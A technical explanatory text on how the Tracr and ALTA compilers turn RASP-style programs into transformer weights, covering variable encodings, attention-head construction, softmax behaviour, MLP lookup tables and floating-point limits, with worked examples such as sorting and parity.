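RASP has no notion of encodings, so Tracr adds annotations with which the programmer can override the categorical default. The `frac_prevs` program needs two:

```
is_x = numerical(tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = numerical(aggregate(prevs, is_x))
```

`indices` must stay categorical because `prevs` uses it for both keys and queries. Without the annotations, Tracr would give `frac_prevs` the same two possible values as `is_x`, true and false. At the second letter of "xacx" the network would write (1/2, 1/2), and the output step would return true or false instead of 1/2.

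When a program needs a quantity in both categorical and numerical form, an MLP converts one into the other. Tracr does this whenever it compiles `selector_width`. If a selector picks $w$ positions, an attention head writes $1/(1+w)$ into a numerical dimension, and the MLP after it converts this number into a one-hot count. For example, a count from 0 to 5 is first stored in one dimension as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 or 1/6, and then as a one-hot vector in six more dimensions.

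Tracr also restricts numerical averages to variables whose only values are 0 and 1. `basis_inference.py`, the file that infers the possible values of each s-op, raises an error if a program averages a variable with any other value. According to a comment in the file, the inference rule does not work for arbitrary values, but most examples average only binary variables.

This restriction exists because later MLPs rely on a list of possible averages, which grows quickly as the inputs take more values. The mean of up to five zeros and ones can take 11 values, of which Tracr's rule lists six. The mean of up to five counts from 0 to 5 can take 51. The attention head itself would average any numbers correctly.

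The check is also looser than its error message suggests. The code drops the decimal part of each value before comparing it with 0 and 1, so 0.5 passes as 0 and 1.9 passes as 1. The fractions in `frac_prevs` pass too, so a program can average them a second time. Tracr's list of possible values is then incomplete even for a maximum length of 2. On the input "xa", the fractions are 1 and 1/2, with mean 3/4, but Tracr lists only 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 1.

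### Buckets and sets in ALTA

In ALTA, the programmer specifies the number of possible values for a categorical variable and a list of numbers, called buckets, for a numerical one. A set variable can hold several values at once, and its encoding has a 1 in the dimension for each value in the set. For example, if the possible values are 0 to 5, the set {1, 4} is encoded as (0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0).

The residual stream stores a numerical variable as the number itself, and attention heads average these numbers without rounding. Only the MLP uses buckets. It rounds each number to the nearest bucket before checking the transition rules. With buckets at 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the rules treat 2.8 as 3. Rounding makes the rules tolerant of small numerical errors, but they cannot distinguish values that fall into the same bucket.

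ALTA's `select` does not accept a test written by the programmer, but set variables make up for this restriction. An attention head selects the positions whose key equals a categorical query or belongs to a set query. For a set query, the score is the dot product of a vector with several ones and a vector with a single one, so it is 1 for members and 0 for all other keys. To let position 2 read from itself and every earlier position, a program stores the set {0, 1, 2} there and uses it as the query. Tracr would encode the test "less than or equal" in the QK matrix, whereas ALTA stores the test's result in a variable. Shaw and colleagues note that set variables allow a selector to have any pattern of zeros and ones.

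Keys cannot be sets, probably because a key that shared two members with the query would score 2, and after the softmax its position would crowd out any position whose key shared only one. Shaw and colleagues do not give a reason for the rule.

The full set of type rules is:

| Use of the variable | Tracr | ALTA |
|---|---|---|
| Query | categorical | categorical or set |
| Key | categorical | categorical |
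| Value that a head copies | numerical, or categorical if the head reads at most one position | numerical, or categorical if the head selects exactly one value |
| Output of the program | categorical or numerical | categorical |

A set variable with members from 0 to 5 takes six dimensions of the residual stream, the same as a categorical count, but it can need many more in the MLP. The programmer must declare every set the variable may hold, and the first layers of the MLP convert the variable into a one-hot vector with one dimension for each declared set. If all subsets of the six values are possible, that vector has 64 dimensions.

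### Why large numbers need more parameters

An MLP in ALTA sorts each number into one of a list of buckets. A program that handles more numbers needs more buckets, and each bucket needs its own weights.

Sum + Modulo, one of the parity programs that Shaw and colleagues wrote, finds the parity of a bit string in a single layer by counting the ones and checking whether the count is odd. A head attends equally to a start token and to every 1 in the string, and averages a variable that is 1 at the start token and 0 elsewhere. With $n$ ones, the average is $1/(1+n)$. Tracr uses the same method to compute `selector_width`. The MLP then has to recover $n$ and its parity from this average, which requires a bucket for every possible $n$.

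For strings with at most 20 ones, the program uses 31 transition rules, each of which takes one hidden unit in the MLP. This total is consistent with ten rules that set the parity to 1, one for each odd count, and 21 rules that clear the head's output, one for each bucket. Allowing two more ones would add three rules. The parity program that passes a running result from one bit to the next needs only 7 rules for strings of any length if it uses relative positions, but it needs more layers.

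A method by David Chiang and Peter Cholak instead avoids the growing table by never calculating the remainder explicitly. Apart from the position encodings, its parameters do not depend on the length of the string, but the numerical precision it requires increases with the length. Shaw and colleagues could not reproduce this advantage in ALTA, where the calculation would again need more buckets for longer strings.

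A program that does arithmetic on two variables needs a much larger MLP. Shaw and colleagues wrote an ALTA program that interprets SUBLEQ, a programming language with a single instruction, which subtracts one memory value from another and jumps to a different place in the program if the result is zero or negative. If memory cells can hold $N$ different values, the compiled MLP needs a number of hidden units proportional to $N^3$, so doubling the range multiplies the size by eight. An earlier construction by Giannou and colleagues needs only a number proportional to $\log N$, and so to the number of binary digits needed to write a value. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the earlier construction does not let programs modify their own instructions and takes nine layers for each instruction, where ALTA takes three. Even so, the difference in size is very large. For a thousand possible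 values, $N^3$ is a billion and $\log_2 N$ is about 10.

Writing numbers as digits also avoids the problem in ALTA. The addition program stores one decimal digit at each position, as a categorical variable with a small range, and adds the digits one pair at a time. No single variable holds the whole number, so the program can add numbers of any length with its 884 transition rules.

### The 2025 changes to ALTA

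In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) changed the compiler so that a numerical variable could grow without enlarging the MLP. They wanted a training objective that favours networks whose function can be computed by a short program. For one of their proofs, they compiled a simulator of a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The MLP and attention weights had to stay the same size however long the machine ran and however much tape it used, but the MLP would have kept growing if every number had needed its own bucket.

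In the new version, a transition rule can add a fixed amount to a numerical variable, which has no buckets. The compiler writes the amount into the second matrix of the MLP, and the residual connection adds it to the variable's old value, so the rule does not depend on that value. ALTA needs only one rule to add 1 to a numerical count, which has no declared maximum. For a categorical count from 0 to 5, it needs five rules, one for each step from 0 to 1, from 1 to 2, and so on.

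However, a rule cannot use a numerical variable as a condition. A program can keep a running total in such a variable but cannot test whether the total is odd, so the Sum + Modulo program would not work with one.

The Turing machine simulator outputs fractions without any rule reading the numerical variable used to compute them. The simulated machine writes each fraction to its tape as a sign followed by two runs of ones, separated by a 0. To produce 3/2, it first writes three ones, and each time a rule adds 1 to the variable `sum` at the start position. After the 0, it writes a single 1 for the denominator. This 1 marks a second position in addition to the start position. An attention head then does the division by averaging `sum` over the two marked positions, where its values are 3 and 0, which gives 3/2. The network returns this number directly, whereas the original compiler accepted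 only a categorical output.

Shaw and colleagues also introduced binary variables, which take up one dimension instead of two. A rule that requires the variable to be 1 gives it a weight of 1, as before, while a rule that requires it to be 0 gives it a weight of −1. If the 0 requirement is the rule's only condition, its hidden unit can compute $1 - x$, which is 1 when $x$ is 0 and 0 when $x$ is 1. With this encoding, the parity program's four yes-or-no variables would need four dimensions instead of eight. However, a zero now represents the value 0, so it can no longer represent null.

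### Limits of number formats

A compiled network uses floating-point arithmetic, which can represent only some numbers exactly. One-hot vectors are fairly safe because their entries are 0 and 1, but a numerical variable can take values that are too large or too precise for the format.

The `sum` variable in the Turing machine simulator has no upper limit in theory. As Shaw and colleagues point out, the weights take only a few different values, so they need little precision, but this does not apply to the activations. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again, so a total that grows in steps of 1 would stop there.

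The softmax is another source of error. Shaw and colleagues note that a compiled network matches its program exactly only as the factor that scales the attention scores goes to infinity. The error is negligible in practice because ALTA sets this factor to 100 by default, which gives a position that a head should ignore about $e^{-100}$, or $4 \times 10^{-44}$, times the weight of a selected one. A 32-bit number is precise to about seven decimal digits, so rounding removes the error.

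For functions of numerical variables, Tracr has a similar setting that controls how closely an MLP approximates the function. Its documentation recommends values between 1 and 100. In theory, higher values improve the approximation, but they also make the weights so large that the calculation can become inaccurate.

Large language models often use bfloat16, a 16-bit format with eight significant binary digits, so they can represent every whole number exactly only up to 256. The next one, 257, needs nine digits and rounds to 256. Once a count $n$ passes about 180, some neighbouring values of $1/(1+n)$ also round to the same number, so a head that counts in this way would give the same result for some different counts.

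Chawla and Dhiman had to work within this limit when they compiled their story generator into a model that uses bfloat16. Each neuron of the generator adds up whole numbers and switches on if the sum $z$ reaches a threshold $\theta$. Two hidden units of the larger model carry out this test:

$$[z \ge \theta] = \mathrm{relu}(z - \theta + 1) - \mathrm{relu}(z - \theta)$$

where relu replaces negative numbers with zero. If $z$ is 10 and $\theta$ is 4, the result is 7 − 6 = 1 and the neuron is on. If $z$ exceeds $\theta$ by 256, the result should be 257 − 256 = 1. But bfloat16 turns 257 into 256, the difference is 0, and the neuron stays off although its sum is far above the threshold.

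A mirrored version of the formula tests whether $z$ is below the threshold, and it reaches the limit at the other end of the range. If the largest and smallest possible sums are at most 511 apart, at least one of the two versions is always exact. Before training the generator, Chawla and Dhiman therefore designed it to stay within this span. In the first layer, each neuron adds 24 numbers between −7 and 7, so its sums span at most 336. In the next two layers, each neuron has at most 500 nonzero weights, all of them 1 or −1, and its inputs are 0 or 1, so the span is at most 500. The scores for the next character stay between −128 and 128, so any two differ by at most 256.

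## How select and aggregate become attention heads

Tracr compiles a selector and the `aggregate` that uses it into one attention head. The selector determines the head's QK matrix, and `aggregate` determines its OV matrix. For example, the program `frac_prevs`, which computes the fraction of "x" among the letters so far, compiles to a model with only one head, which averages `is_x` over the positions that the selector `prevs` picks.

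### Filling in the QK matrix

The selector `prevs` tests whether the key's index is less than or equal to the query's index. With a maximum length of 5, there are five possible queries and five possible keys. The compiler runs the test on all 25 pairs and writes down the results, with one row for each query and one column for each key:

$$\begin{bmatrix}1&0&0&0&0\\1&1&0&0&0\\1&1&1&0&0\\1&1&1&1&0\\1&1&1&1&1\end{bmatrix}$$

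The second row belongs to query 1. It has ones in the columns for keys 0 and 1, because the second letter should read from the first letter and itself.

The residual stream of this network has 14 dimensions, so the QK matrix is 14 by 14. The compiler puts the small table in the rows for the query's dimensions and the columns for the key's dimensions. In `frac_prevs`, both the query and the key are `indices`. In the list-reversing program, the rows would belong to `opp_index` and the columns to `indices`. Because queries and keys are one-hot, the score of each pair is one entry of the table, 1 if the selector picks the pair and 0 if not.

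Tracr then adds one entry, $\beta$, for the BOS token, in the row of the constant `one` and the column of `tokens:bos`. Every position has a 1 in `one`, but only the BOS token has a 1 in `tokens:bos`, so the entry adds $\beta$ to the BOS token's score for every query. The table of test results adds nothing to that score because the BOS token has no index. Lindner and colleagues set $\beta$ to 1/2 for an ordinary `aggregate`.

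The last step multiplies everything by 100. This factor is called the inverse temperature. If $\tilde W_{QK}$ is the matrix that contains only the test results, and $x_{\text{one}}$ and $x_{\text{bos}}$ are unit vectors for the two special dimensions, the finished matrix is

$$W_{QK} = 100\left(\tilde W_{QK} + \beta\, x_{\text{one}}\, x_{\text{bos}}^{\top}\right)$$

For `frac_prevs` it has fifteen entries of 100, one entry of 50 and 180 zeros.

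### The softmax in numbers

On the input "xacx", the letter "a" should read from two of the four letters, the first "x" and itself. Its scores and the resulting attention weights are:

| | BOS | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 50 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight | $10^{-22}$ | 1/2 | 1/2 | $2 \times 10^{-44}$ | $2 \times 10^{-44}$ |

Dividing every exponential by $e^{100}$ leaves the attention weights unchanged and makes them easier to calculate. The two selected letters then contribute 1 each to the total, the BOS token contributes $e^{-50}$, and the other two letters contribute $e^{-100}$ each. The total is barely more than 2, so each selected letter gets a weight of almost exactly 1/2. Most of the remaining weight goes to the BOS token, because its score is halfway between those of the selected and unselected letters, but this weight is far too small to change a 32-bit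 result.

With a smaller factor the leakage would matter. The same row gives these weights at three inverse temperatures:

| Inverse temperature | BOS | Each selected letter | Each unselected letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.003 | 0.498 | 0.00002 |
| 100 | $10^{-22}$ | 0.5 | $2 \times 10^{-44}$ |

At an inverse temperature of 1, the head would compute a fraction of 0.41 for the letter "a" instead of 0.5. It would give too little weight to the first "x" and some weight to the last "x", which it should ignore.

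The selector `prevs` always picks at least one position, because each letter reads from itself. If the test were "less than" instead of "less than or equal", the first letter would have no letters to read from. Its scores would be 50 for the BOS token and 0 for all four letters. After the softmax, the BOS token would have a weight of practically 1 and each letter about $e^{-50}$, or $2 \times 10^{-22}$. The total leakage grows with the number of letters, but it would be only about $2 \times 10^{-16}$ for a million of them.

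Without a BOS token, all the scores in this row would be 0, and the softmax would give each letter a weight of 1/4. The softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so a row of zeros, which selects nothing, produces the same weights as a row of 100s, which selects everything. The program with "less than" would give the first letter a fraction of 1/2, the share of "x" in the whole word, although no letters come before it.

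Any $\beta$ between 0 and 1 would solve this problem in principle. The value 1/2 leaves equal margins, putting the BOS token's score 50 below that of any selected letter and 50 above that of any unselected one. Lindner and colleagues chose this device for practical reasons, though they note that trained models sometimes show similar behaviour.

### What the head copies

The OV matrix for `frac_prevs` has a single nonzero entry, a 1 in the row of `is_x` and the column of `frac_prevs`. At the letter "a", the head averages the first letter's `is_x`, which is 1, with the `is_x` of "a", which is 0, and writes 1/2 into `frac_prevs`.

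If the value is categorical, the OV matrix needs one such entry for each possible value. In the reversing program, it connects `tokens:h` to the output dimension for "h", `tokens:e` to the output dimension for "e", and so on.

In both programs, the row for `tokens:bos` contains only zeros. A head that attends to the BOS token therefore writes nothing, which matches RASP's default of 0 for an empty selector row. Tracr's function for building heads can produce other defaults by putting them in the `tokens:bos` row, but the compiler accepts only 0 for a numerical `aggregate` and only "no value" for a categorical one.

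For a categorical s-op, "no value" is a vector of zeros, which encodes nothing. If the program outputs this vector, the decoding step still returns some token, and Tracr's own tests skip these positions. If a later selector uses the vector as a query, it picks out no row of the table, so all the letters score 0 and the head attends to the BOS token, even if the selector's test is always true.

### Counting positions

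An attention head's weights always add up to 1, so it can only output averages, not the number of positions it reads from. To get that number, Tracr makes the head always attend to the BOS token as well and measures that token's share of the attention weight.

For `selector_width`, Tracr sets $\beta$ to 1, which gives the BOS token the same score as a selected letter. The OV matrix copies `tokens:bos`, which is 1 at the BOS token and 0 everywhere else, into a new numerical dimension. If the selector picks $w$ of $n$ letters, the head writes

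$$x = \frac{e^{100}}{e^{100} + w\,e^{100} + (n-w)\,e^{0}} \approx \frac{1}{1+w}$$

The MLP in the same layer recovers the count from the head's output $x$ as $w = 1/x - 1$. For example, when the selector matches equal letters in "hello", each "l" attends to both "l"s and to the BOS token. The head writes 1/3, and the MLP computes 3 − 1 = 2. When the selector selects nothing, the head writes 1 and the count is 0, so empty rows need no special treatment.

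RASP programs cannot access the BOS token, which only the compiler uses. Lindner and colleagues therefore make `selector_width` a basic operation instead of compiling it from other RASP operations, which would be less efficient.

### Sorting a list

A program that sorts a list of distinct numbers uses both kinds of head:

```
lower = select(tokens, tokens, <)
target = selector_width(lower)
fetch = select(target, indices, ==)
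result = aggregate(fetch, tokens)
```

The first two lines count how many numbers in the list are smaller than each number. This count is the number's place in the sorted list, as long as places start from 0. The last two lines fetch, for each place, the number that belongs there. On the list 7, 2, 5:

| | Position 0 | Position 1 | Position 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `tokens` | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| Positions that `lower` picks | 1 and 2 | none | 1 |
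| Output of the first head | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 |
| `target`, from the MLP | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Position that the second head reads | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| `result` | 2 | 5 | 7 |

At position 0, the second head's query is the index 0, and the only matching key is the `target` of the number 2, so the head copies the 2 to position 0. The network has two layers, and the second MLP does nothing.

Lindner and colleagues print this program with other variable names and with "less than or equal" in the first line. That comparison does not work when indices start from 0, because each number would be included in its own count and the values of `target` would be 3, 1 and 2. Position 0 would stay empty, and the 7 would disappear because the list has no position 3. They describe the count as the number of smaller elements, which matches "less than".

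The sorting program also shows why Tracr has to clean up the BOS position after counting. At that position, the first head attends only to the BOS token and writes 1, which the MLP turns into a count of 0. If this count stayed in the residual stream, the BOS token would match the query 0 as if it were the number that belongs in place 0. The second head would then give it a score of 1 for the match plus the usual 1/2, more than the real number's 1. Position 0 would attend to the BOS token and remain empty. The MLP therefore subtracts both the 1 and the code for the count 0 at the BOS position.

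Duplicates cause a different problem. On the list 5, 2, 5, the counts are 1, 0 and 1, so both 5s have the same target and no number goes to position 2. The original RASP sorting program breaks ties by position, using a combined selector:

```
select(tokens, tokens, <) or
  (select(tokens, tokens, ==) and select(indices, indices, <))
```

This counts the numbers that are smaller and the equal numbers that come earlier, which gives the targets 1, 0 and 2. Tracr cannot compile it.

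### Which selectors fit in one head

RASP lets programs combine selectors freely with "and", "or" and "not". Each attention head has a single QK matrix, so the compiler would have to express the combined selector in that matrix.

The compiler can implement "not" by reversing the test before filling in the table, or by changing the sign of the table so that the positions to read from score 0 and all others score −1. With the second method, the BOS token's score has to be −1/2.

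"And" also works, by adding the two tables. Suppose a head should read from positions that come earlier and hold the same letter. For the last letter of "xacx", the scores before the multiplication by 100 are:

| | BOS | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comes earlier | | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Same letter | | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum | 3/2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only the first "x" passes both tests. After the multiplication it scores 200 and every other letter scores 100, so it gets nearly all the attention. The BOS token now has to score 3/2 to lie between the letters that pass both tests and those that pass one. For counting, it has to score 2. The same method works for any number of tests $k$ if the BOS token scores $k - 1/2$. Lindner and colleagues credit a user of the web forum LessWrong with correcting a mistake about "and" in an earlier draft of the Tracr paper.

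In logic, "and" and "not" are enough to build every other combination. "A or B" is the same as "not (not A and not B)". But when the compiler applies the two constructions in turn, the minus signs cancel:

$$-\left(-\tilde W^{A} - \tilde W^{B}\right) = \tilde W^{A} + \tilde W^{B}$$

This is the same matrix as for "and". In the "xacx" example, all four letters pass at least one test and should each get a weight of 1/4, but the first "x" scores 200 and gets all the weight. The construction for "and" produces the right attention weights, but its scores take three values instead of two, so another operation cannot build on them. Adding the tables works for "or" if no position can pass both tests, because no score then reaches 2.

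A cleverer choice of matrix does not help in general. Suppose each position holds a letter, a or b, and a digit, 0 or 1, and a head should read from positions with the same letter or the same digit. For the query a0, it should select a0, a1 and b0 but not b1. If the letter and the digit have separate dimensions, the score of a key is a contribution from its letter plus a contribution from its digit. This means that

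$$s(a0) + s(b1) = s(a1) + s(b0)$$

The three selected keys need equal scores, because softmax gives unequal scores unequal weights. If all three score $c$, the equation gives $s(b1) = c$ as well. The head then reads from b1, which it should ignore.

Lindner and colleagues prove a broader result for two selectors A and B whose queries and keys lie in separate subspaces. Their proof compares the scores of different queries. With "same letter" as A and "same digit" as B, it goes as follows:

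1. Consider queries and keys that all have the digit 1. B selects every such pair, so the keys a1 and b1 must have equal scores. This holds whether the query's letter is a or b.
2. A head's preference for one key letter over the other is the sum of a part that depends on the query's letter and a part that depends on the query's digit. For the digit 1 this sum is zero with either query letter. The query letters a and b must therefore contribute the same amount.
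3. Now let the query's digit be 0 and keep the keys' digit at 1. B selects nothing, so A alone should decide: the query a0 should prefer a1, and b0 should prefer b1. But the two query letters contribute the same amount, so both queries have the same preference.

The same reasoning applies to any A that selects different keys for different queries. "Or" can therefore fit in one head only if one of the two selectors is constant, or if each selector picks, for every query, either nothing or the same fixed set of keys. Lindner and colleagues leave open whether one head is enough in the fixed-set case. The calculation with four keys rules out many of these cases, since it applies whenever a single query can have keys that both selectors accept, keys that both reject, keys that only the first accepts, and keys that only the second accepts.

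The result does not apply to selectors that use the same queries and the same keys, because the compiler can combine their tests before it fills in the table. For example, it can merge a "less than" test and an "equal" test into a single "less than or equal" test. Tracr supports only this kind of combination.

### Product variables and their cost

A programmer can always get around the restriction by joining variables together. In the example, a new s-op holds the letter and digit as a pair, with the four possible values a0, a1, b0 and b1. Each pair has its own dimension, so the compiler can fill in a separate entry for every combination of query and key:

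| Query | a0 | a1 | b0 | b1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| a1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| b0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| b1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

To combine `select(A, B, ==)` with `select(C, D, ==)`, the program must pair key A with key C and query B with query D. The code printed by Lindner and colleagues instead pairs A with B and C with D, which mixes keys with queries and produces a different selector.

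Combining two variables into pairs multiplies their dimensions. Ten letters and a hundred positions take 110 dimensions if the network stores them separately but 1,000 if it stores them as pairs, and the table for a head that compares pairs has a million entries. The network also needs an MLP to compute the pairs before the head can use them. Lindner and colleagues could have automated this rewriting but decided against it because of the size and because each selector would no longer correspond to exactly one attention head.

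Tracr's method for sorting with duplicates adds a small multiple of the position to each key. This also requires a dimension for every pair of key and position.

Sorting needs only a count, so a more efficient method is possible in principle. No number is both smaller than another and equal to it, so the two parts of the combined selector never overlap. One head could count the smaller numbers and another could count the equal numbers that come earlier, which requires only "and". An MLP would then add the counts. For 5, 2, 5, the counts are 1, 0, 1 and 0, 0, 1, which add up to the correct targets 1, 0, 2. Tracr would first have to support "and" for selectors with different inputs.

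### Attention heads in ALTA

In ALTA, the programmer defines a head by naming four variables: the query, the key, the value and the output. The test is always equality or, for a set query, membership:

$$S_{ij} = [\,\text{key}_j = \text{query}_i\,] \qquad\text{or}\qquad S_{ij} = [\,\text{key}_j \in \text{query}_i\,]$$

Here $i$ is the position that reads and $j$ is the position it reads from. Shaw and colleagues print the formula with $i$ and $j$ swapped on the right-hand side, which contradicts their parity program. In that program, the query is the index of the left neighbour and the key is a position's own index, so each position should read from its left neighbour, but the printed formula would make it read from its right neighbour.

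Any other test has to happen before the head runs. Shaw and colleagues point out that the MLP before an attention layer can set the query and key variables to whatever the program requires. No MLP runs before the first attention layer, so its queries and keys have to come from the embedding, which can depend only on the token or on the position.

To read from positions with the same letter or the same digit, an ALTA program also needs a key with four values, one for each letter-digit pair, even though its queries can be sets. The query at a position that holds a0 would be the set {a0, a1, b0}.

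Each ALTA head has its own output variable and copies only one value, so the parity program needs two heads with the same query and key to fetch the neighbour's parity and `done` flag. In principle, a single head could fetch both, since an OV matrix can copy several variables at once.

ALTA has no counterpart to Tracr's BOS default, so if a head selects nothing, its output is undefined. The interpreter catches any later use of that output, but the compiled network does not. All the scores in an empty row are equal, so the head would average over the whole sequence. The programmer has to prevent this. In the parity program, the first position has no left neighbour, so the program uses that position's own index as the query. The position then reads its own parity, which does no harm because its `done` flag is set from the start.

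ALTA programs can also restrict a head to certain relative positions, such as the position immediately to the left. The compiler does this with relative position biases, which are numbers the head adds to a score depending on the distance and direction between the two positions. The head then selects a position only if it passes both the selector and the relative position test. This lets a head find its neighbour without a variable for the index, and so without a maximum length. Tracr's heads, by contrast, can compare positions only through the one-hot `indices`.

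### Causal masks

Most language models use causal attention, in which a mask stops each position from reading later ones so that the model can generate text one token at a time. In RASP, however, every position can read the whole sequence. Tracr's output has the decoder-only architecture of GPT models, but all the networks in the main part of Lindner and colleagues' paper run without the mask.

Tracr has an option to compile causal networks. The translation stays almost the same, and the BOS token remains visible to every position because it comes first. But the causal mask changes what some programs compute. Because the mask already hides later letters, `frac_prevs` can be simplified by replacing `prevs` with a selector that picks everything.

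The reversing program breaks under the mask because it needs to read to the end of the input to find its length. Each position now counts only the letters up to and including itself, so on "hey" the computed `length` is 1, 2, 3 instead of 3, 3, 3. The program subtracts the index and 1 from `length` to find which position to read. It gets 0 every time, so the network returns "hhh" instead of "yeh".

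A causal network cannot reverse or sort a list in place, however the program is rewritten, because the first output depends on later inputs that the first position cannot attend to. It can do these tasks only if it writes the answer after the end of the input.

Shaw and colleagues focus on networks without a causal mask, but ALTA programs can also run in a decoder, with a causal mask and an outer loop that generates the tokens. Programs are written and compiled the same way in both cases. The parity program gives the same result with or without the mask, since no position reads from positions to its right.

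## How elementwise functions become MLP lookup tables and rules

An elementwise function in a program becomes an MLP. In Tracr, the MLP has two matrices separated by a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. An MLP's size depends on its number of hidden units, which are the values that pass through the ReLU. Tracr's MLPs store an answer for every possible input, while ALTA's store only the changes a program can make.

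### Tables with one input

Suppose a program needs to know whether a count from 0 to 3 is even or odd. The count is a one-hot vector of length 4, and the result is a one-hot vector with the dimensions "even" and "odd". Tracr uses the matrices

$$W_1 = \begin{bmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\1&0\\0&1\end{bmatrix} \qquad W_2 = \begin{bmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{bmatrix}$$

The count 2 has the code (0, 0, 1, 0), so multiplying it by $W_1$ gives the third row of $W_1$, (1, 0), which is the code for "even". This row contains no negative numbers, so the ReLU leaves it unchanged, and $W_2$ copies it to the residual stream. The MLP needs one hidden unit for each possible result, so it needs two here.

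A comment in Lindner and colleagues' code describes the opposite order, in which the first matrix copies the input and the second contains the table. Both orders work for one-hot results, but they differ when the result is a number. Tracr's block for turning a categorical variable into a numerical one also puts the table in the first matrix, before the ReLU. If a program subtracts 2 from the token 1, the hidden unit receives −1, the ReLU turns it into 0, and the network writes 0 instead of −1. The block's tests miss this error because they contain only functions with positive results. The order in the comment would avoid the error but would need one hidden unit for each input value.

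### Tables with two inputs

Functions of two variables need the ReLU. For example, the "exclusive or" of two bits $x$ and $y$ is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. A single matrix can only add a contribution from $x$ to a contribution from $y$, so its results for (0, 0) and (1, 1) would have the same total as its results for (0, 1) and (1, 0), but the correct totals are 0 and 2.

Tracr gives each pair of values its own hidden unit:

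$$h_{ij} = \mathrm{relu}(x_i + y_j - 1)$$

Here $x_i$ is the dimension of the stream that is 1 when $x$ has the value $i$, and $y_j$ is the same for $y$. If both are 1, the unit is 1. If only one of them is 1, the sum is 0, and if neither is, the ReLU turns −1 into 0. For two bits, the first matrix is:

| | $h_{00}$ | $h_{01}$ | $h_{10}$ | $h_{11}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `x:0` | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
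| `x:1` | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| `y:0` | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| `y:1` | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| `one` | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The constant dimension `one` supplies the −1. If both bits are 1, the four sums are −1, 0, 0 and 1, so only $h_{11}$ is active. The second matrix contains the table of results, sending $h_{00}$ and $h_{11}$ to the dimension for 0, and $h_{01}$ and $h_{10}$ to the dimension for 1. When both bits are 1, the MLP therefore writes the code for 0.

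To compute a different function of the same two variables, the compiler only has to change the second matrix. If the function has no result for some pair, as with division by zero, that pair's row stays empty and the network writes nothing.

The number of hidden units in a lookup table is the product of the number of values each input can take. The list-reversing program uses such a table to compute `length - indices`. With a maximum length of 5, Tracr infers six possible values for `length` and five for `indices`, so the table needs 30 hidden units. Half of them are never active, because an index is always smaller than the length. With a maximum length of 1,000, the subtraction would need 1,001,000 hidden units.

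### Numbers and buckets

A numerical variable has only one dimension, so no row of a matrix belongs to a particular value. Tracr uses the first matrix and the ReLU to find the listed value closest to the number, and the second matrix to write that value's result.

The MLP that turns the output of a counting head into a count works like this. For counts from 0 to 3, the head writes 1, 1/2, 1/3 or 1/4. Tracr sorts these numbers and places a threshold halfway between each pair of neighbours:

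| Input | 1/4 | | 1/3 | | 1/2 | | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | | 0.29 | | 0.42 | | 0.75 | |
| Count | 3 | | 2 | | 1 | | 0 |

For each threshold $t$, two hidden units together form a step:

$$\mathrm{step}_t(x) = \mathrm{relu}(100(x - t) + 1) - \mathrm{relu}(100(x - t))$$

The step is 1 if $x$ is above the threshold and 0 if $x$ is clearly below it. One more hidden unit, which is always 1, supplies the result for the smallest input. Each step then adds the difference between one result and the next. In this case every difference is −1:

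$$\text{count} = 3 - \mathrm{step}_{0.29}(x) - \mathrm{step}_{0.42}(x) - \mathrm{step}_{0.75}(x)$$

The input 1/2 lies above the first two thresholds, so the count is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1.

For a categorical count, the second matrix adds and subtracts one-hot vectors instead of numbers. It starts with the code for 3, and each step removes one code and adds the next. After two steps only the code for 1 is left:

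$$e_3 + (e_2 - e_3) + (e_1 - e_2) = e_1$$

With $m$ listed values, the block has $m - 1$ thresholds and therefore $2m - 1$ hidden units.

Here Tracr rounds the result of $1/x - 1$ to a whole number before putting it in the table. Without rounding, floating-point arithmetic could turn a count of 2 into something like 2.0000000000000004, which would not match the dimension labelled 2.

The factor of 100 limits how close together two inputs can be. Each step rises from 0 to 1 over a distance of 0.01 just below its threshold, so two neighbouring inputs must be at least 0.02 apart. The inputs for the counts 6 and 7 are 1/7 and 1/8, which differ by only 0.018. At first the error is small, but for a count of 10, the step that separates 10 from 9 is about 0.55 instead of 0. The MLP then writes

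$$0.45\,e_{10} + 0.55\,e_9$$

and the decoding step, which picks the largest entry, returns 9. By this arithmetic, Tracr cannot count to ten with its default setting, and 100 is also the highest value that its documentation calls reasonable. One test in the code builds the counting block for sequences of up to 50 tokens, but it checks only that the construction raises no error and never runs the block.

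A function can also be undefined for one of the listed inputs. If a program computes $1/x$ for a variable that can be 0, 1, 2 or 3, Tracr logs a warning and leaves 0 out of the list. The network then treats an input of 0 as if it were the neighbouring value, 1, and returns $1/1 = 1$.

Tracr supports functions of two numerical variables only if they have the form $ax + by$, so it rejects a product of two variables. These linear functions need no buckets. The ReLU would erase negative numbers, so the MLP splits each input into a positive and a negative part and recombines them, using $x = \mathrm{relu}(x) - \mathrm{relu}(-x)$. This takes a small number of hidden units, which does not depend on the range of the inputs. Tracr's bracket-checking program uses this method to subtract the fraction of closing brackets from the fraction of opening brackets.

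Linear functions can also be used to subtract categorical variables with fewer hidden units. A program can convert both variables to numbers, subtract them, and sort the difference into buckets to make it categorical again. For `length - indices` with a maximum length of 1,000, the difference has 2,000 possible values, so the last step takes 3,999 hidden units instead of about a million. However, the conversions may need additional layers.

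### More than two inputs, and merged operations

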